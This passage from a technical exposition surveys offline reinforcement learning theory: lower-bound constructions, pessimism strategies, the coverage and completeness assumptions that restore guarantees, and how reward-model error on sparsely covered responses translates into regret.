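A small example in *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows where the difficulty comes from. An episode starts in state A. Action L leads to state B, where both actions give a reward of 1. Action R leads to state C, where one action gives 1 and the other gives 0. Two environments differ only in which action gives 1 in C, and the data contain no records from C.

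L and R have the same optimal value, because someone who knew the environment could earn 1 after either action. The class containing only the two optimal value functions is Bellman complete, and the data cover an optimal policy, which chooses L. However, a method that accepts any action with the highest value may choose R, and it then has to guess in C.

The remedy is to choose L, since the data show where it leads and the values of the actions there. Liu and colleagues point out that particular algorithms fail on this example and that existing methods can handle it. A lower bound for every algorithm requires an example that also hides which action leads to the familiar state.

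### Four families of environments

In the construction of Liu and colleagues, an episode has three steps. The learner first chooses action u or v. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and leads to a random state in a group called W_A. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ and leads to a random state in W_B. Each group has m states, and the learner does not know which states belong to which group. These states have only one action, which gives no reward and leads from W_A to the final state s_A and from W_B to the final state s_B.

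In the final states, the learner chooses among x, y and z. The rewards depend on whether x or y is the good action in s_A:

| Action | s_A, x good | s_A, y good | s_B, x good | s_B, y good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| y | −2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

There are four families, because either u or v can lead to W_A and either x or y can be good. Each family contains one environment for every way of splitting the 2m middle states into two equal groups. (Rescaling brings the −2 back into the usual reward range.)

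The data contain n records from each step. In the start state, u and v are equally common. The middle states are all equally common. The two final states are also equally common, but z is the only action recorded in them.

The best policy goes to s_B and chooses z, for a return of 3/2 + Δ. Each state-action pair it visits appears in the data at least half as often as under the policy, so its coverage coefficient is 2. The policy that goes to s_A and chooses the good action there returns 3/2, only Δ less, but its coefficient is infinite.

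A learner that chooses wrongly at the start ends up in s_A and can see that it is there. It knows that z gives 0 and that one of x and y gives 1, but guessing between x and y gives −1/2 on average. It should therefore choose z, and its regret is 1 + Δ.

### A complete class that does not reveal the groups

If the agent takes the best action in the final state, every middle state is worth 1, whichever group it belongs to. Q⋆ therefore depends only on which of u and v is worth 3/2 + Δ and which of x and y is good. The class F consists of the four resulting functions.

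The class is also complete. At the last step, the Bellman update of any function is the reward, which matches one of the two versions in the class. At the middle step, the highest value in either final state is 1 under all four functions, so the update is 1 at every middle state. At the first step, the update is the reward plus 1, which is also in the class.

The middle states all have a value of 1, but a learner can collect it only from W_B, where the last action is z. From W_A, it would have to know whether x or y is good, which it cannot learn from any amount of data. Q⋆ gives the return under the best later choices, even if the learner cannot identify them.

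All four functions give the start state a value of 3/2 + Δ, so the learner knows the best possible return before it sees any data, but not how to achieve it.

### How much data the learner needs

The learner can find out whether u or v leads to W_B in two ways. It can compare their average rewards, but distinguishing 1/2 from 1/2 + Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² records. It can also look for a middle state that appears in both a first-step record and a second-step record. If u led to that state and the state led to s_B, the learner knows that u leads to W_B. As in Foster and colleagues' construction, such matches are rare when there are many states, and the learner needs on the order of √S records to find one.

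Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues combines the two. For any Δ between 0 and 1/4 and arbitrarily large S, there is a family of environments with a class of four functions that is complete and contains every Q⋆, and with a coverage coefficient for the best policy bounded by a constant. To reach an expected regret of ε, every algorithm needs at least on the order of

(1/ε) · min{ √S, 1/Δ² }

separate records. The factor 1/ε comes from making the hard problem rare, as Foster and colleagues did.

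With Δ = 0.01 and 10⁸ states, √S and 1/Δ² are both 10,000. Omitting constants, the bound is 40,000 records for a regret of 0.25 and a million for a regret of 0.01. The proof's constants are much weaker. For the three-step problem, they guarantee a regret of 0.25 only up to about 150 records per step.

A direct calculation shows that the difficulty lasts much longer than that. Suppose the learner uses a link if it finds one and otherwise picks whichever of u and v has the higher average reward. For the three-step problem with Δ = 0.01 and 10⁸ middle states, the approximate results are:

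| Records per step | Chance of a link | Chance of a wrong first choice | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 46% | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 37% | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 6% | 0.06 |

In an ordinary bandit with two arms whose mean rewards are 0.50 and 0.51, a learner that cannot tell the arms apart loses at most 0.01, and choosing at random loses 0.005 on average. Keeping regret below 0.06 therefore requires no data. This is why on the order of 1/ε² samples are enough in earlier settings, however small the gap is. In the construction of Liu and colleagues, the same gap of 0.01 separates u from v, but confusing them causes a loss of 1.01, because the learner then reaches a state where it cannot tell which action to take.

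If Δ = 0, the rewards of u and v contain no information, and only the number of states limits the bound. A problem with 10⁹⁴ states, like the earlier 20-word example, would then require on the order of 10⁴⁷ records. If Δ = 1/4, however, 1/Δ² is only 16 and the theorem rules out almost nothing. The construction depends on a near tie between the best action and another, and excluding such ties is one way to restore a guarantee.

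### Whole trajectories

Complete episodes would make the three-step problem easy, because a single episode shows whether its first action led to s_A or s_B. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues adapt Jia and colleagues' reduction, which uses random redraws to break the connection between early and late steps.

They replace the single middle step with a number of layers that grows with the horizon H, each with its own two hidden groups. In all but the last of these layers, action 1 leads to a random state in the same group of the next layer, while action 2 leads to a random state from both groups. The logging policy chooses each action half the time. Taking action 2 once erases all information about the first choice, and with many layers almost every episode uses action 2 at least once.

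The fixed policy that Jia and colleagues evaluated never used action 2. Here the learner chooses the policy, so Liu and colleagues give action 2 a reward of −2 to make action 1 strictly better. The class remains complete and still has four functions, which now give action 1 a value of 1 and action 2 a value of −1 in these layers.

The coverage coefficient of the best policy is at most 4, however many layers there are, because in every layer half the records come from the right group and half of those contain action 1. The logging policy almost never makes the whole sequence of correct choices, but this doesn't raise the coefficient, which is calculated from the frequencies at each step separately.

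For whole trajectories, the theorem gives a bound on the order of

(1/(ε · poly(H))) · min{ 2^H, √S, 1/Δ² }

where poly(H) is a polynomial in H. With Δ = 0.01 and 10⁸ states, the term 2^H no longer matters once H reaches 14, and the minimum is again 10,000, although the polynomial reduces the bound. Interaction would still make the problem easy. A learner that tries u once and then always chooses action 1 sees immediately which final state u leads to.

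### Two kinds of pessimism

Suppose the data have narrowed the possibilities to a set of plausible environments. Liu and colleagues distinguish two ways of being pessimistic about them. Policy-centred pessimism is the familiar kind, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case return:

π̂ = argmax over π of min over M of J_M(π)

Value-centred pessimism starts from the set of plausible optimal value functions. It picks the function with the lowest value in the start state and follows that function's greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest value. This reverses the order of maximising over policies and minimising over environments, since it finds the environment where the best policy has the lowest value and then acts as if that environment were the true one.

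Their one-state example has two arms and two plausible value functions, f₁ and f₂. With a gap parameter of 0.01, the values and the resulting regrets are:

| | Value under f₁ | Value under f₂ | Regret if f₁ is true | Regret if f₂ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Arm 2 | 0 | 0.51 | 1 | 0 |

The lowest value of arm 1 is 0.49 and that of arm 2 is 0, so policy-centred pessimism picks arm 1. Value-centred pessimism compares the highest value under each function, which is 1 for f₁ and 0.51 for f₂. It selects f₂ because its highest value is lower, and therefore picks arm 2. This choice avoids a loss of 0.02 if f₂ is correct but incurs a loss of 1 if f₁ is correct.

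The safest choice may not be the greedy choice under any plausible function. In another example from Liu and colleagues, arm 1 is worth 1 under one function and 0 under the other, arm 2 is the reverse, and arm 3 is worth 0.99 under both. Arm 3 is always within 0.01 of the best arm, but value-centred pessimism cannot choose it because it is not the best arm under either function.

Value-centred pessimism is common with classes for Q⋆ because these classes lack the information that the other kind of pessimism needs. In a one-step problem, Q⋆ is the reward of each arm, so it gives the return of every policy. Over several steps, it gives an action's return only when the best actions follow. In the four families, for example, the value of 3/2 for u does not show that u followed by z would earn 1/2.

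Chen and Jiang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, show what value-centred pessimism can and cannot do. Their learner has a class of candidate value functions and a second class containing the ratio of how often the best policy visits each state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. Reweighting the data by this ratio gives an estimate of a candidate's average Bellman error under the best policy. The learner discards candidates with large errors and picks the remaining one with the lowest value at the start.

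This start value is a good estimate of the best return. Suppose the average Bellman error of a remaining function f is at most e at each step of the best policy. The highest value in a state is at least the value of the best policy's action there. That value is in turn, on average, at least the reward plus the next state's value, minus e. Repeating this over H steps gives

f(s₁) ≥ J(π⋆) − He

Q⋆ also remains in the set, so the lowest start value is at most J(π⋆). The estimate is therefore within He of the best return, and this argument requires data only along the best policy's path.

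The greedy policy of f can still be bad, because it may leave that path. In a counterexample by Chen and Jiang, the best policy earns 1, and another first action leads to a state where every policy earns 0. A false value function also gives that action a value of 1 but is correct everywhere on the best path. The true and false functions have the same start value and no detectable error, so the algorithm may pick the false one, take the bad action, and have a regret of 1 even with infinite data.

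Value-centred pessimism can do even worse in the four families. All four functions have the same start value, so minimizing that value does not narrow the choice. With Δ = 0.01 and too few records to rule out any of the functions, the algorithm may choose one whose greedy policy goes to s_A and takes the action that gives −2. The return is then −1.5 and the regret 3.01.

Policy-centred pessimism would avoid x and y, toss a coin between u and v, and then choose z. This policy earns 1.005 on average in every environment, so its regret is 0.505. It is much safer, but no algorithm can guarantee a lower regret across the four families without a link or enough rewards to tell u from v.

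### Competing with a covered policy

*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) applies policy-centred pessimism to general function classes. For each policy, the algorithm keeps the functions that approximately satisfy the policy's Bellman equation on the data, and uses the lowest start value among them as a lower bound on the policy's return. It outputs the policy with the highest lower bound. That policy's return is at least nearly as high as that of any comparator the data cover well, even if the data don't cover the best policy.

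Their guarantee does not contradict the lower bound, because it requires the class to contain the value function of every candidate policy and to be complete for all of them. In the four families, the policy that always chooses z in the final states earns 0 from a state in W_A and 1 from a state in W_B. Its value function therefore differs between the two groups, so the class needs a different function for every possible split. With 10⁸ middle states, the logarithm of the class size is about 69 million, and the guarantee requires at least on the order of that many samples.

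If the class only has to contain Q⋆, competing with an arbitrary covered policy can be impossible even when there are no near ties. Liu and colleagues change the first rewards so that the mean is 0.6 for u and 0.5 for v, whichever of them leads to W_B. A learner can then tell from a modest number of records that u has the higher optimal value. The comparator is the policy that goes to s_B and chooses z, so its coverage coefficient is still 2.

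The learner still does not know which action leads to s_B. If u does, the comparator earns 1.6, and a learner that chooses v and then z earns 0.5. If v does, the comparator earns 1.5, and a learner that chooses u and then z earns 0.6. Even the best randomization between u and v leaves a worst-case shortfall of about 0.5 until the learner finds a link. When v leads to s_B, the best policy goes to s_A and uses an action that is not in the data. This result therefore does not rule out learning when the data cover the best policy and every state has a clear best action.

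## Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Each impossibility proof contains a step that some extra assumption would block. These steps are easier to find with the inequality behind most positive results in view. Suppose a learner settles on a value function f and follows its greedy policy. The Bellman error of f is f − 𝒯f, the difference between its prediction and the correct label. In the discounted version, the regret is at most

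[ average of 𝒯f − f over the best policy's visits + average of f − 𝒯f over the greedy policy's visits ] / (1−γ)

If a function's mean squared Bellman error on the data is e², full coverage with constant C limits that error to Ce² under any policy, so the regret is at most 2e√C/(1−γ). This guarantee requires that the learner can recognize a function with small Bellman errors on the data, and that the data cover both the optimal policy and the learned one.

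### Completeness with full coverage

If F contains 𝒯f for every f in F, the learner can recover 𝒯f by regression and compare it with f. Chen and Jiang prove that with completeness and full coverage, fitted Q-iteration reaches a regret of ε/(1−γ) with on the order of

C · ln(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)⁴)

samples, where δ is the allowed failure probability.

In Foster and colleagues' construction, the low family's function appears correct in a high-family environment because it matches its labels on average. But its mean squared Bellman error at the intermediate states is about 1.7, which a regression that separated planted states from decoys would detect. A complete class makes such a regression possible, but the log of the class's size grows in proportion to S, and so does the number of samples in the guarantee. The guarantee is therefore consistent with the lower bound.

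Completeness blocks a different step in the linear instance of Wang and colleagues, where regression can leave zero Bellman error at every pair in the data but a hidden error in the special state. If the linear class were complete, 𝒯f would be linear in the features, and so would f − 𝒯f. The data cover every coordinate direction, so if f − 𝒯f were zero on the data, it would also be zero in the special state.

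### Data from every possible next state

*Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) replaces the completeness assumption with a stronger coverage assumption, known as pushforward coverage. It requires that, in every state, each action appear in the data with probability at least 1/C_A. It also requires that no state be more than C_S times as likely at the start of an episode, or after any state-action pair, as it is in the data. This second requirement applies even to pairs that no policy reaches.

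This rules out Foster and colleagues' construction, which requires that the data contain no records from state Z. A decoy in the low family leads to Z with probability 3/4, so with C_S = 16 at least 4.7% of the records must start in Z.

Without completeness, the learner still needs a way to recognize Q⋆. The algorithm of Xie and Jiang compares candidate functions two at a time. It rounds their values to a grid and groups two state-action pairs together if each rounded function has the same value on both pairs. Within each group, it averages a candidate's labels before comparing them with the candidate's predictions, which removes the variance that biases least squares.

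If one of the two candidates is Q⋆, functions that are constant on the groups can represent it, up to rounding. Among these functions, only Q⋆ matches its averaged labels, because each averaged update shrinks the largest difference between any two of them by a factor of γ. The two-state example in which every θ fitted the data shows that linear classes lack this property. Each candidate's score is its largest mismatch over all its comparisons. A false candidate may have small mismatches when compared with other false candidates, but its score also includes the comparison with Q⋆. The algorithm outputs the candidate with the lowest score.

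Comparing functions in pairs keeps the number of groups manageable. With 100 grid values, grouping by two functions creates at most 10,000 groups, whereas grouping by 20 at once could create 10⁴⁰. The number of samples is of order C² ln(|F|/δ)/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) up to logarithmic factors, where C = C_A · C_S.

Pushforward coverage severely restricts the environment. If a transition is deterministic, its next state must make up at least 1/C_S of the data, so a deterministic environment can have at most C_S different next states. For a system that writes text one word at a time, C_S would have to be at least the number of possible texts. The assumption is more reasonable when transitions are random and pass through a few hidden factors. Xie and Jiang show that in this case some data distribution has a small C_S, regardless of the number of states.

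### Classes that can evaluate every policy

The opening inequality needs full coverage because the greedy policy could visit any state and action. Policy-centred pessimism needs good coverage only of the comparator because, as in the proof for LCB, the shortfall against any comparator is at most the gap between the comparator's return and the learner's lower bound on that return. However, the learner needs a function class from which it can compute the return of any policy, and a class for Q⋆ does not provide this.

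A class of environment models restores a guarantee because each model specifies all the rewards and transition probabilities. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, show that single-policy coverage is enough if the model class contains the true environment. Chen and Jiang's earlier result for model classes assumed full coverage. The lower bounds of Foster and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues use two or four value functions to represent a huge number of environments. Assuming a model class blocks this step because the class needs a separate model for each environment, so the logarithm of its size grows in proportion to S.

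The Bellman-consistent method of Xie and colleagues instead uses a class F of value functions that is realizable and complete for every policy in a candidate set Π. With high probability, the shortfall against a covered comparator is then at most of order

√(C · ln(|F||Π|/δ)/n) / (1−γ)²

The C in this bound can be much smaller than the usual coverage coefficient. Xie and colleagues define it as the largest ratio, over all f in F, of the mean squared Bellman error on the comparator's visits to that on the data. In the workshop example, the data were split evenly between running and repairing, so the usual coefficient was infinite for the partial repair, which has features (0.6, 0.8). But if a linear function is wrong by w₁ for running and w₂ for repairing, its squared error for the partial repair is (0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂)², which is at most twice its average squared error on the data. C is therefore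 2 in a one-step problem. In the linear instance of Wang and colleagues, C is infinite because the Bellman error can be zero on the data and positive in a special state.

If the data cover only part of the comparator's path, the bound gains a term that depends on how much the functions consistent with the data disagree on the uncovered part. This term is zero if they agree there.

### Density ratios

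Each of these guarantees requires some condition to hold for every policy, function or next state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a guarantee that requires only that the learner's classes contain two particular functions and that the data cover particular good policies.

Their learner chooses how often to visit each state-action pair, instead of choosing a policy directly. These frequencies d must satisfy a flow equation in every state, so that visits to the state match arrivals from elsewhere plus starts there. With d = w · μ, the learner looks for the weights w that maximize

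average reward under d − α · (average of h(w) over the data)

subject to the flow equations. The function h can be the square of the weight, so that the penalty discourages policies that rely on rare records. Each flow equation has a multiplier v(s), and with α = 0 the best multipliers are the optimal state values. One class must contain the optimal weights and another the optimal multipliers.

In the high family of the lower bound by Foster and colleagues, the best policy visits planted states and never visits decoys, so its weights are positive on planted states and zero on decoys. The weights therefore identify the planted states, which the construction hides from the learner. The weight class must contain a different function for each planted subset, so its log-size again grows in proportion to S.

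The penalty resolves ties. In the example where L leads to a familiar state B and R to an unrecorded state C, both actions have value 1. Zhan and colleagues show that without a penalty, the algorithm cannot distinguish weights that choose L from weights that choose R, even with infinite data. The penalized problem has a unique solution, which chooses L because the weights cannot put any visits on a state that is absent from the data. Its multipliers also no longer give B and C the same value.

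The learner needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to compete with the best policy of the penalized problem and 1/ε⁶ to compete with the best policy overall. The second guarantee requires the data to cover both policies. In a variant, the practitioner caps the weights, and the learner competes with the best policy within that cap. This variant does not assume that the data cover a good policy, but its guarantee is only as good as the best policy the cap allows.

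The sample sizes these guarantees require differ greatly. If we ignore constants and logarithms and set C = 16, γ = 0.9 and the allowed regret to 1 out of a maximum return of 10, the formula of Xie and colleagues gives about 160,000 samples. Chen and Jiang's formula gives 16 million, Xie and Jiang's gives 260 trillion, and Zhan and colleagues', with a quadratic penalty, gives 1.7 × 10¹⁹. The papers define C differently and these figures are upper bounds, so the true requirements may be much lower.

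### Decision complexity and estimation error

Liu and colleagues prove a general bound that separates two sources of regret when the class contains only Q⋆ and the data cover only the best policy. The learner starts with a confidence set of value functions that the data have not ruled out. Let M be any environment whose optimal value function is in this set, and let π_M be its best policy. For each f in the set, define the discrepancy

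D_M(f) = ( E[ sum over steps of f(s, a) − r − maxₐ′ f(s′, a′) ] )²

where the expectation is over episodes that π_M produces in M.

The estimation error is the largest discrepancy D_M(f) over the confidence set when M is the true environment. It measures how well the data determine the values along the best policy's path. The decision complexity is

min over ρ, max over M, of { regret of ρ in M − λ · max over f of D_M(f) }

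where ρ is a random choice of policy and λ is a positive weight. It measures how much regret the remaining uncertainty can force on a learner that chooses as cautiously as possible. If the confidence set contains Q⋆, a learner that uses the minimizing ρ has

expected regret ≤ decision complexity + λ · estimation error

The proof uses the fact that the true environment is one of the candidates M, so its regret minus λ times its discrepancy cannot exceed the maximum over those candidates.

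The four families from the lower bound of Liu and colleagues show how decision complexity and estimation error can differ. With Δ = 0.01 and no link between records, all four functions remain in the confidence set. Along the best policy's path they are wrong by at most Δ, so the estimation error is 0.0001. For λ = 100, the decision complexity is 0.495 and the weighted estimation error is 0.01. Their sum, 0.505, is the regret from tossing a coin between u and v and then choosing z. Raising λ increases the weighted estimation error and reduces the decision complexity by the same amount.

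The subtracted discrepancy limits the environments that the learner must guard against. For example, u and v could both lead to s_A without changing Q⋆. The best policy would then depend on x or y, which are absent from the data. The four functions disagree by 3 about these actions, so the discrepancy is about 9, and even a modest λ rules out this environment.

Three conditions limit the decision complexity. One is a value gap, meaning that in every state the best action is better than any other by at least Δ. Each time π_M departs from the greedy policy of Q⋆, the learner loses at most H in M, and the value according to Q⋆ falls by at least Δ, which shows up as a Bellman error. If E is the estimation error, the decision complexity is at most H²/(2λΔ²) + λE, and the best λ gives a total regret of at most 2H√E/Δ. This bound equals 6 in the four families, so it is trivial there, as the lower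 bound requires. The algorithm can run without knowing the gap, whereas Chen and Jiang's value-centred method from 2022 needed either the gap or further interaction to achieve a similar guarantee.

A value gap is impossible when actions vary continuously, because actions close to the best one are almost as good. A curved decision boundary can replace it. This condition requires that Q⋆ is linear in the features, with weight vector θ, and that the loss from choosing another action is at least κ times the distance between its feature vector and the best action's, raised to a power β. If the available feature vectors form a unit circle and θ has length 1, the loss is exactly half the squared distance, so κ = 1/2 and β = 2. If they form a square with one side perpendicular to θ, all actions on that side can tie for best and the condition fails. Liu and colleagues also assume that actions with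 similar features have similar values under every policy. The regret is then of order E^(1/(2β)), or E^(1/4) for the circle.

Regularization changes the objective. A common version subtracts α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's policy and a fixed reference policy at each step. The best policy is then unique and changes smoothly with the estimated values. The regret on the new objective is at most a constant times √E, but when H = 3 the constant grows from about 1,100 at α = 1 to about 98,000 at α = 0.1.

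Regularization breaks an assumption of the lower bound in the four families, and which one depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy always chooses z in the final states, x and y have infinite penalties. States in W_A are then worth 0 and those in W_B are worth 1, so a realizable class must distinguish the two groups. If the reference policy sometimes chooses x and y, the best regularized policy does too, and its coverage coefficient is infinite.

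There are also three ways to limit the estimation error:

- With completeness, it is of order C · H³ · ln(|F||G|/δ)/n, where G is a class that contains the Bellman update of every f in F.
- With weight realizability, the learner has a class W that contains the best policy's density ratio. If B is the largest weight in the class, the error is of order B² · H⁴ · ln(|F||W|/δ)/n.
- With low Bellman rank and paired sampling, it is of order C′ · H² · √(ln(|F|/δ)/n), where C′ measures how well the policies that produced the data represent the best one.

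Low Bellman rank means that a function's average Bellman error under a policy is the inner product of two short vectors, one for the policy and one for the function. Coverage then concerns directions in the space of policies rather than individual states. In paired sampling, each sample is two independent records from the same randomly drawn policy, and the learner multiplies their Bellman errors instead of squaring one of them. In the workshop, the true value of repairing had an average squared error of 0.0324 solely because transitions are random. The average product of two independent errors is zero, as it should be for a correct function. Liu and colleagues prove that dropping either the pairs or the coverage of policies makes efficient learning impossible.

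Any of the three decision conditions can be combined with any of the three estimation conditions, and seven of the nine combinations are new. Regularization with completeness matches the setting of Conservative Q-Learning, a widely used algorithm that previously had guarantees only in the tabular case. Liu and colleagues prove that their decision complexity is sufficient but do not prove that it is necessary. Computing the minimizing ρ exactly is also difficult.

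### Positive and negative results together

In the table, "yes" means that a number of samples polynomial in the permitted quantities is enough. "Tie-breaker" means a value gap, a curved decision boundary or regularization. With regularization, the class and coverage refer to the regularized problem.

| Function class | Coverage | Data format | Verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q⋆, complete | Full | Separate records | Yes | Chen and Jiang |
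| Q⋆, complete | Finite, but exponential in the horizon | Any | No | Chen and Jiang |
| Q⋆ only | Pushforward | Separate records | Yes | Xie and Jiang |
| Values of all policies | Full | Separate records | No | Foster and colleagues |
| Values of all policies, linear | Feature coverage only | Separate records | No | Wang and colleagues |
| Values of all policies, linear | Full | Whole trajectories | Yes | Tkachuk and Weisz |
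| Value of the evaluated policy only | Full | Whole trajectories | No, for evaluation | Jia and colleagues |
| True environment model | Single-policy | Separate records | Yes | Uehara and Sun |
| Values of all policies, complete for each | Single-policy | Separate records | Yes | Xie and colleagues |
| Penalized weights and multipliers | Single-policy | Separate records | Yes | Zhan and colleagues |
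| Q⋆, complete, linear | Single-policy | Separate records | Yes | Golowich and Moitra |
| Q⋆, complete, general | Single-policy | Separate records or trajectories | No | Liu and colleagues |
| Q⋆ with completeness or density ratios, plus a tie-breaker | Single-policy | Separate records | Yes | Liu and colleagues |
| Q⋆ with low Bellman rank, plus a tie-breaker | Policy features | Paired records | Yes | Liu and colleagues |

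### Whether a practitioner can check the assumptions

Most of these assumptions concern Q⋆ or the transition probabilities, which the practitioner does not know. Data can sometimes refute an assumption but rarely confirm it.

In Foster and colleagues' first construction, about 19% of the records end in Z and none starts there, which is strong evidence against pushforward coverage. But the records do not show whether any policy can reach Z, so full coverage could still hold. In very large environments, nearly every state appears at most once, so a missing state no longer stands out. Pessimistic methods that compete with whatever policies the data cover are safer in this respect because the practitioner does not need to know which policies those are, but the practitioner then does not know how good the comparator is.

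Completeness is hard to justify from knowledge of the problem. Chen and Jiang examine classes containing every function that is constant on given groups of states. Such a class is complete exactly when all states in a group earn the same rewards and have the same probabilities of leading to each group. Merging planted states with decoys preserves Q⋆ but violates this condition, because only decoys lead to Z. A practitioner could fit a richer class to the labels and compare its predictions with F's on new records. If the richer class predicts the labels better, F is not complete. If it does not, F may still be incomplete, because in this construction no regression can detect the problem until the same states recur.

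Testing whether a class contains Q⋆ is also difficult, because Bellman errors cannot in general be estimated from separate records. Xie and Jiang's comparison method can help choose among a small number of trained value functions, but its guarantee is fragile when none of them is exactly right. With C = 16 and γ = 0.9, the guarantee still allows a regret of 3.6 out of 10 when a candidate is within 0.001 of Q⋆ everywhere. Environment models are easier to test because they predict observable rewards and next states, but requiring a model class to include the true environment is a stronger assumption than completeness.

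A value gap must hold in every state, but near ties are common whenever two actions have similar effects. Regularization and paired sampling are more practical because the practitioner can choose the reference policy and the size of the penalty, and whoever collects the data can record two independent samples from each policy. Regularization still requires coverage and a suitable function class, and its guarantee applies to the penalized return. The policy that maximizes this return may not be the one with the highest reward.

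## From reward-model error to regret

In the problems so far, the data contained true rewards, sometimes with noise. In reward learning, the learner has to estimate the rewards from a fixed set of human judgments. If each episode is a single step, the learner doesn't need to estimate transitions or perform Bellman updates, but insufficient coverage is still a problem.

Let r⋆(x, a) be the true reward of response a to prompt x, and r̂(x, a) the learned reward. The labelled prompts and responses come from the data distribution μ. J(π) is the expected true reward of policy π, and Ĵ(π) is its expected learned reward.

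### Two sources of regret

Adding and subtracting the learned rewards of the best policy π⋆ and the learner's policy π̂ splits the regret into three parts:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = [J(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆)] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

Since π̂ maximizes the learned reward, the middle part is at most zero. Therefore

regret ≤ average of r⋆ − r̂ under π⋆ + average of r̂ − r⋆ under π̂

The first average is large if the reward model underrates the best policy's responses, and the second is large if it overrates the learner's. Neither is an average over the data. To convert them, let e² be the mean squared error on the data. As with Bellman errors, the mean squared error under π is at most C(π)e², and the average error is at most the square root of that, which gives

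regret ≤ (√C(π⋆) + √C(π̂)) · e

Single-policy coverage limits C(π⋆) but not C(π̂), because the learner picks π̂ after fitting the reward model. Full coverage limits both.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove a slightly sharper version in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. They first subtract the average error for each prompt, since adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change which response is best. They also average the coverage ratio over prompts instead of taking the maximum. With these changes, C − 1 replaces C under both square roots. A policy then contributes nothing to the bound if, for each prompt, it gives the only response in the data.

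### One response in a thousand

Suppose there is one prompt with two responses. The common response makes up 99.9% of the data, and the reward model correctly scores it at 0.99. The rare response makes up the other 0.1%. Its true reward is 0, but the model scores it at 1. The average error and the mean squared error are both 0.001. A policy that maximizes the learned reward gives the rare response every time and has a regret of 0.99.

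The inequality is almost exact here. The model makes no error on the common response, so the first average is zero. The rare response has a coverage coefficient of 1,000, so the second is at most √(1,000 × 0.001) = 1. Making the misjudged response rarer does not reduce the regret. If it makes up one in a million records, the mean squared error falls to 0.000001, but the coefficient rises to a million and the regret is still 0.99.

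The model can also underestimate the rare response. Suppose the common response has a true reward of 0.01 and the rare one has a true reward of 1, but the model scores the rare one at 0. The policy then always gives the common response, and its regret is again 0.99. Here π⋆ always gives the rare response, so it is the policy with a coefficient of 1,000.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that if the reward model's average error is at most ε, a policy's true value can be as low as its learned value minus ε · C(π), so the average error alone can't give a tighter bound. This worst case occurs when all the error is on the responses that the policy favours most relative to the data.

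### Two reward functions and one dataset

Regret can also be high when the reward model has no error on its data. Suppose every labelled response is worth 0 and the data contain no labels for responses b and c. In one environment b is worth 1 and c is worth 0, and in the other the values are reversed. The labels are the same in both, so by the two-environment method every learner has a regret of at least 1/2 in one of them.

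A reward model that scores every labelled response at 0 has zero error in both cases. Changing the loss function or network architecture may change how the model scores b and c, but the scores will not depend on which case is true. More labels for the same responses would not help either. The learner needs a label for b or c, or prior knowledge that rules out one of the two reward functions.

Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound for responses that are rare instead of missing. Let ε be the lowest mean squared error that any function in the learner's class F can achieve on the data. For rewards between 0 and 1 and N labels, every learner has an expected regret of at least

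(1/48) · ( √(Cε) + √(C · log₂|F| / N) )

on some problem, even if the data cover every response with coefficient C. The second term is the usual cost of having too few labels. The first term does not fall as N grows, and it has the same form as the upper bound, √C times the root mean squared error.

The first term comes from a group of prompts that account for half the probability. Each has a common response worth 0.5 and a rare one worth either more or less, but every function in F scores both at 0.5. When C = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the rare response is worth about 0.64 or 0.36, and each of its labels is a random 0 or 1 with that average. With a million labels and 4,300 of these prompts, each rare response gets only about one label, too few to tell 0.64 from 0.36. Every learner, including one that uses functions outside F, therefore has an expected regret of at least about 0.018. The number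 of prompts in the construction grows with the number of labels, so collecting more labels does not remove the difficulty.

### Coverage relative to a reward class

The example with b and c allows any reward for an unlabelled response. A restricted class of reward functions can carry information from labelled responses to unlabelled ones. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, measure this with

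D²(x, a) = max over g, h in F of (g(x, a) − h(x, a))² / (average of (g − h)² over the data)

D² is small at (x, a) if any two functions in F that nearly agree on the data must also nearly agree on (x, a). Without any restriction on F, D² is 1 divided by the frequency of (x, a) in the data, so it is infinite for an unlabelled response. For linear functions of a feature vector φ, D² is φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, where Σ is the feature covariance matrix. Averaging D² over the best policy's responses gives a form of single-policy coverage.

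Suppose the reward is a linear function of two features, which indicate whether a response is detailed and whether it is technical. Half of the labelled responses are detailed but not technical, with features (1, 0), and half are technical but not detailed, with features (0, 1). No labelled response is both, so the usual coverage coefficient is infinite for a response with both features, but D² is only 4.

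A linear class does not help if the two features always occur together in the data. If every labelled response has features (1, 1) or (0, 0), one linear function can put weight 1 on detail and 0 on technical language, and another can do the reverse. They agree on the data but differ by 1 on a response that is only detailed, which is the same situation as with b and c.

The class must also contain the true reward. Suppose detailed responses and technical ones are each worth 0.5, but responses that combine the two are unreadable and worth 0. A linear model fitted to the first dataset has no error on that data, but it wrongly predicts a reward of 1 for the combination. The policy that maximizes the predicted reward has a regret of 0.5.

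Lee and colleagues use the class differently, to limit which responses the data must cover. A greedy policy only gives responses that some function in F ranks first, so if no function in F ranks gibberish first, the data do not need to cover gibberish.

### Maximum likelihood with four responses

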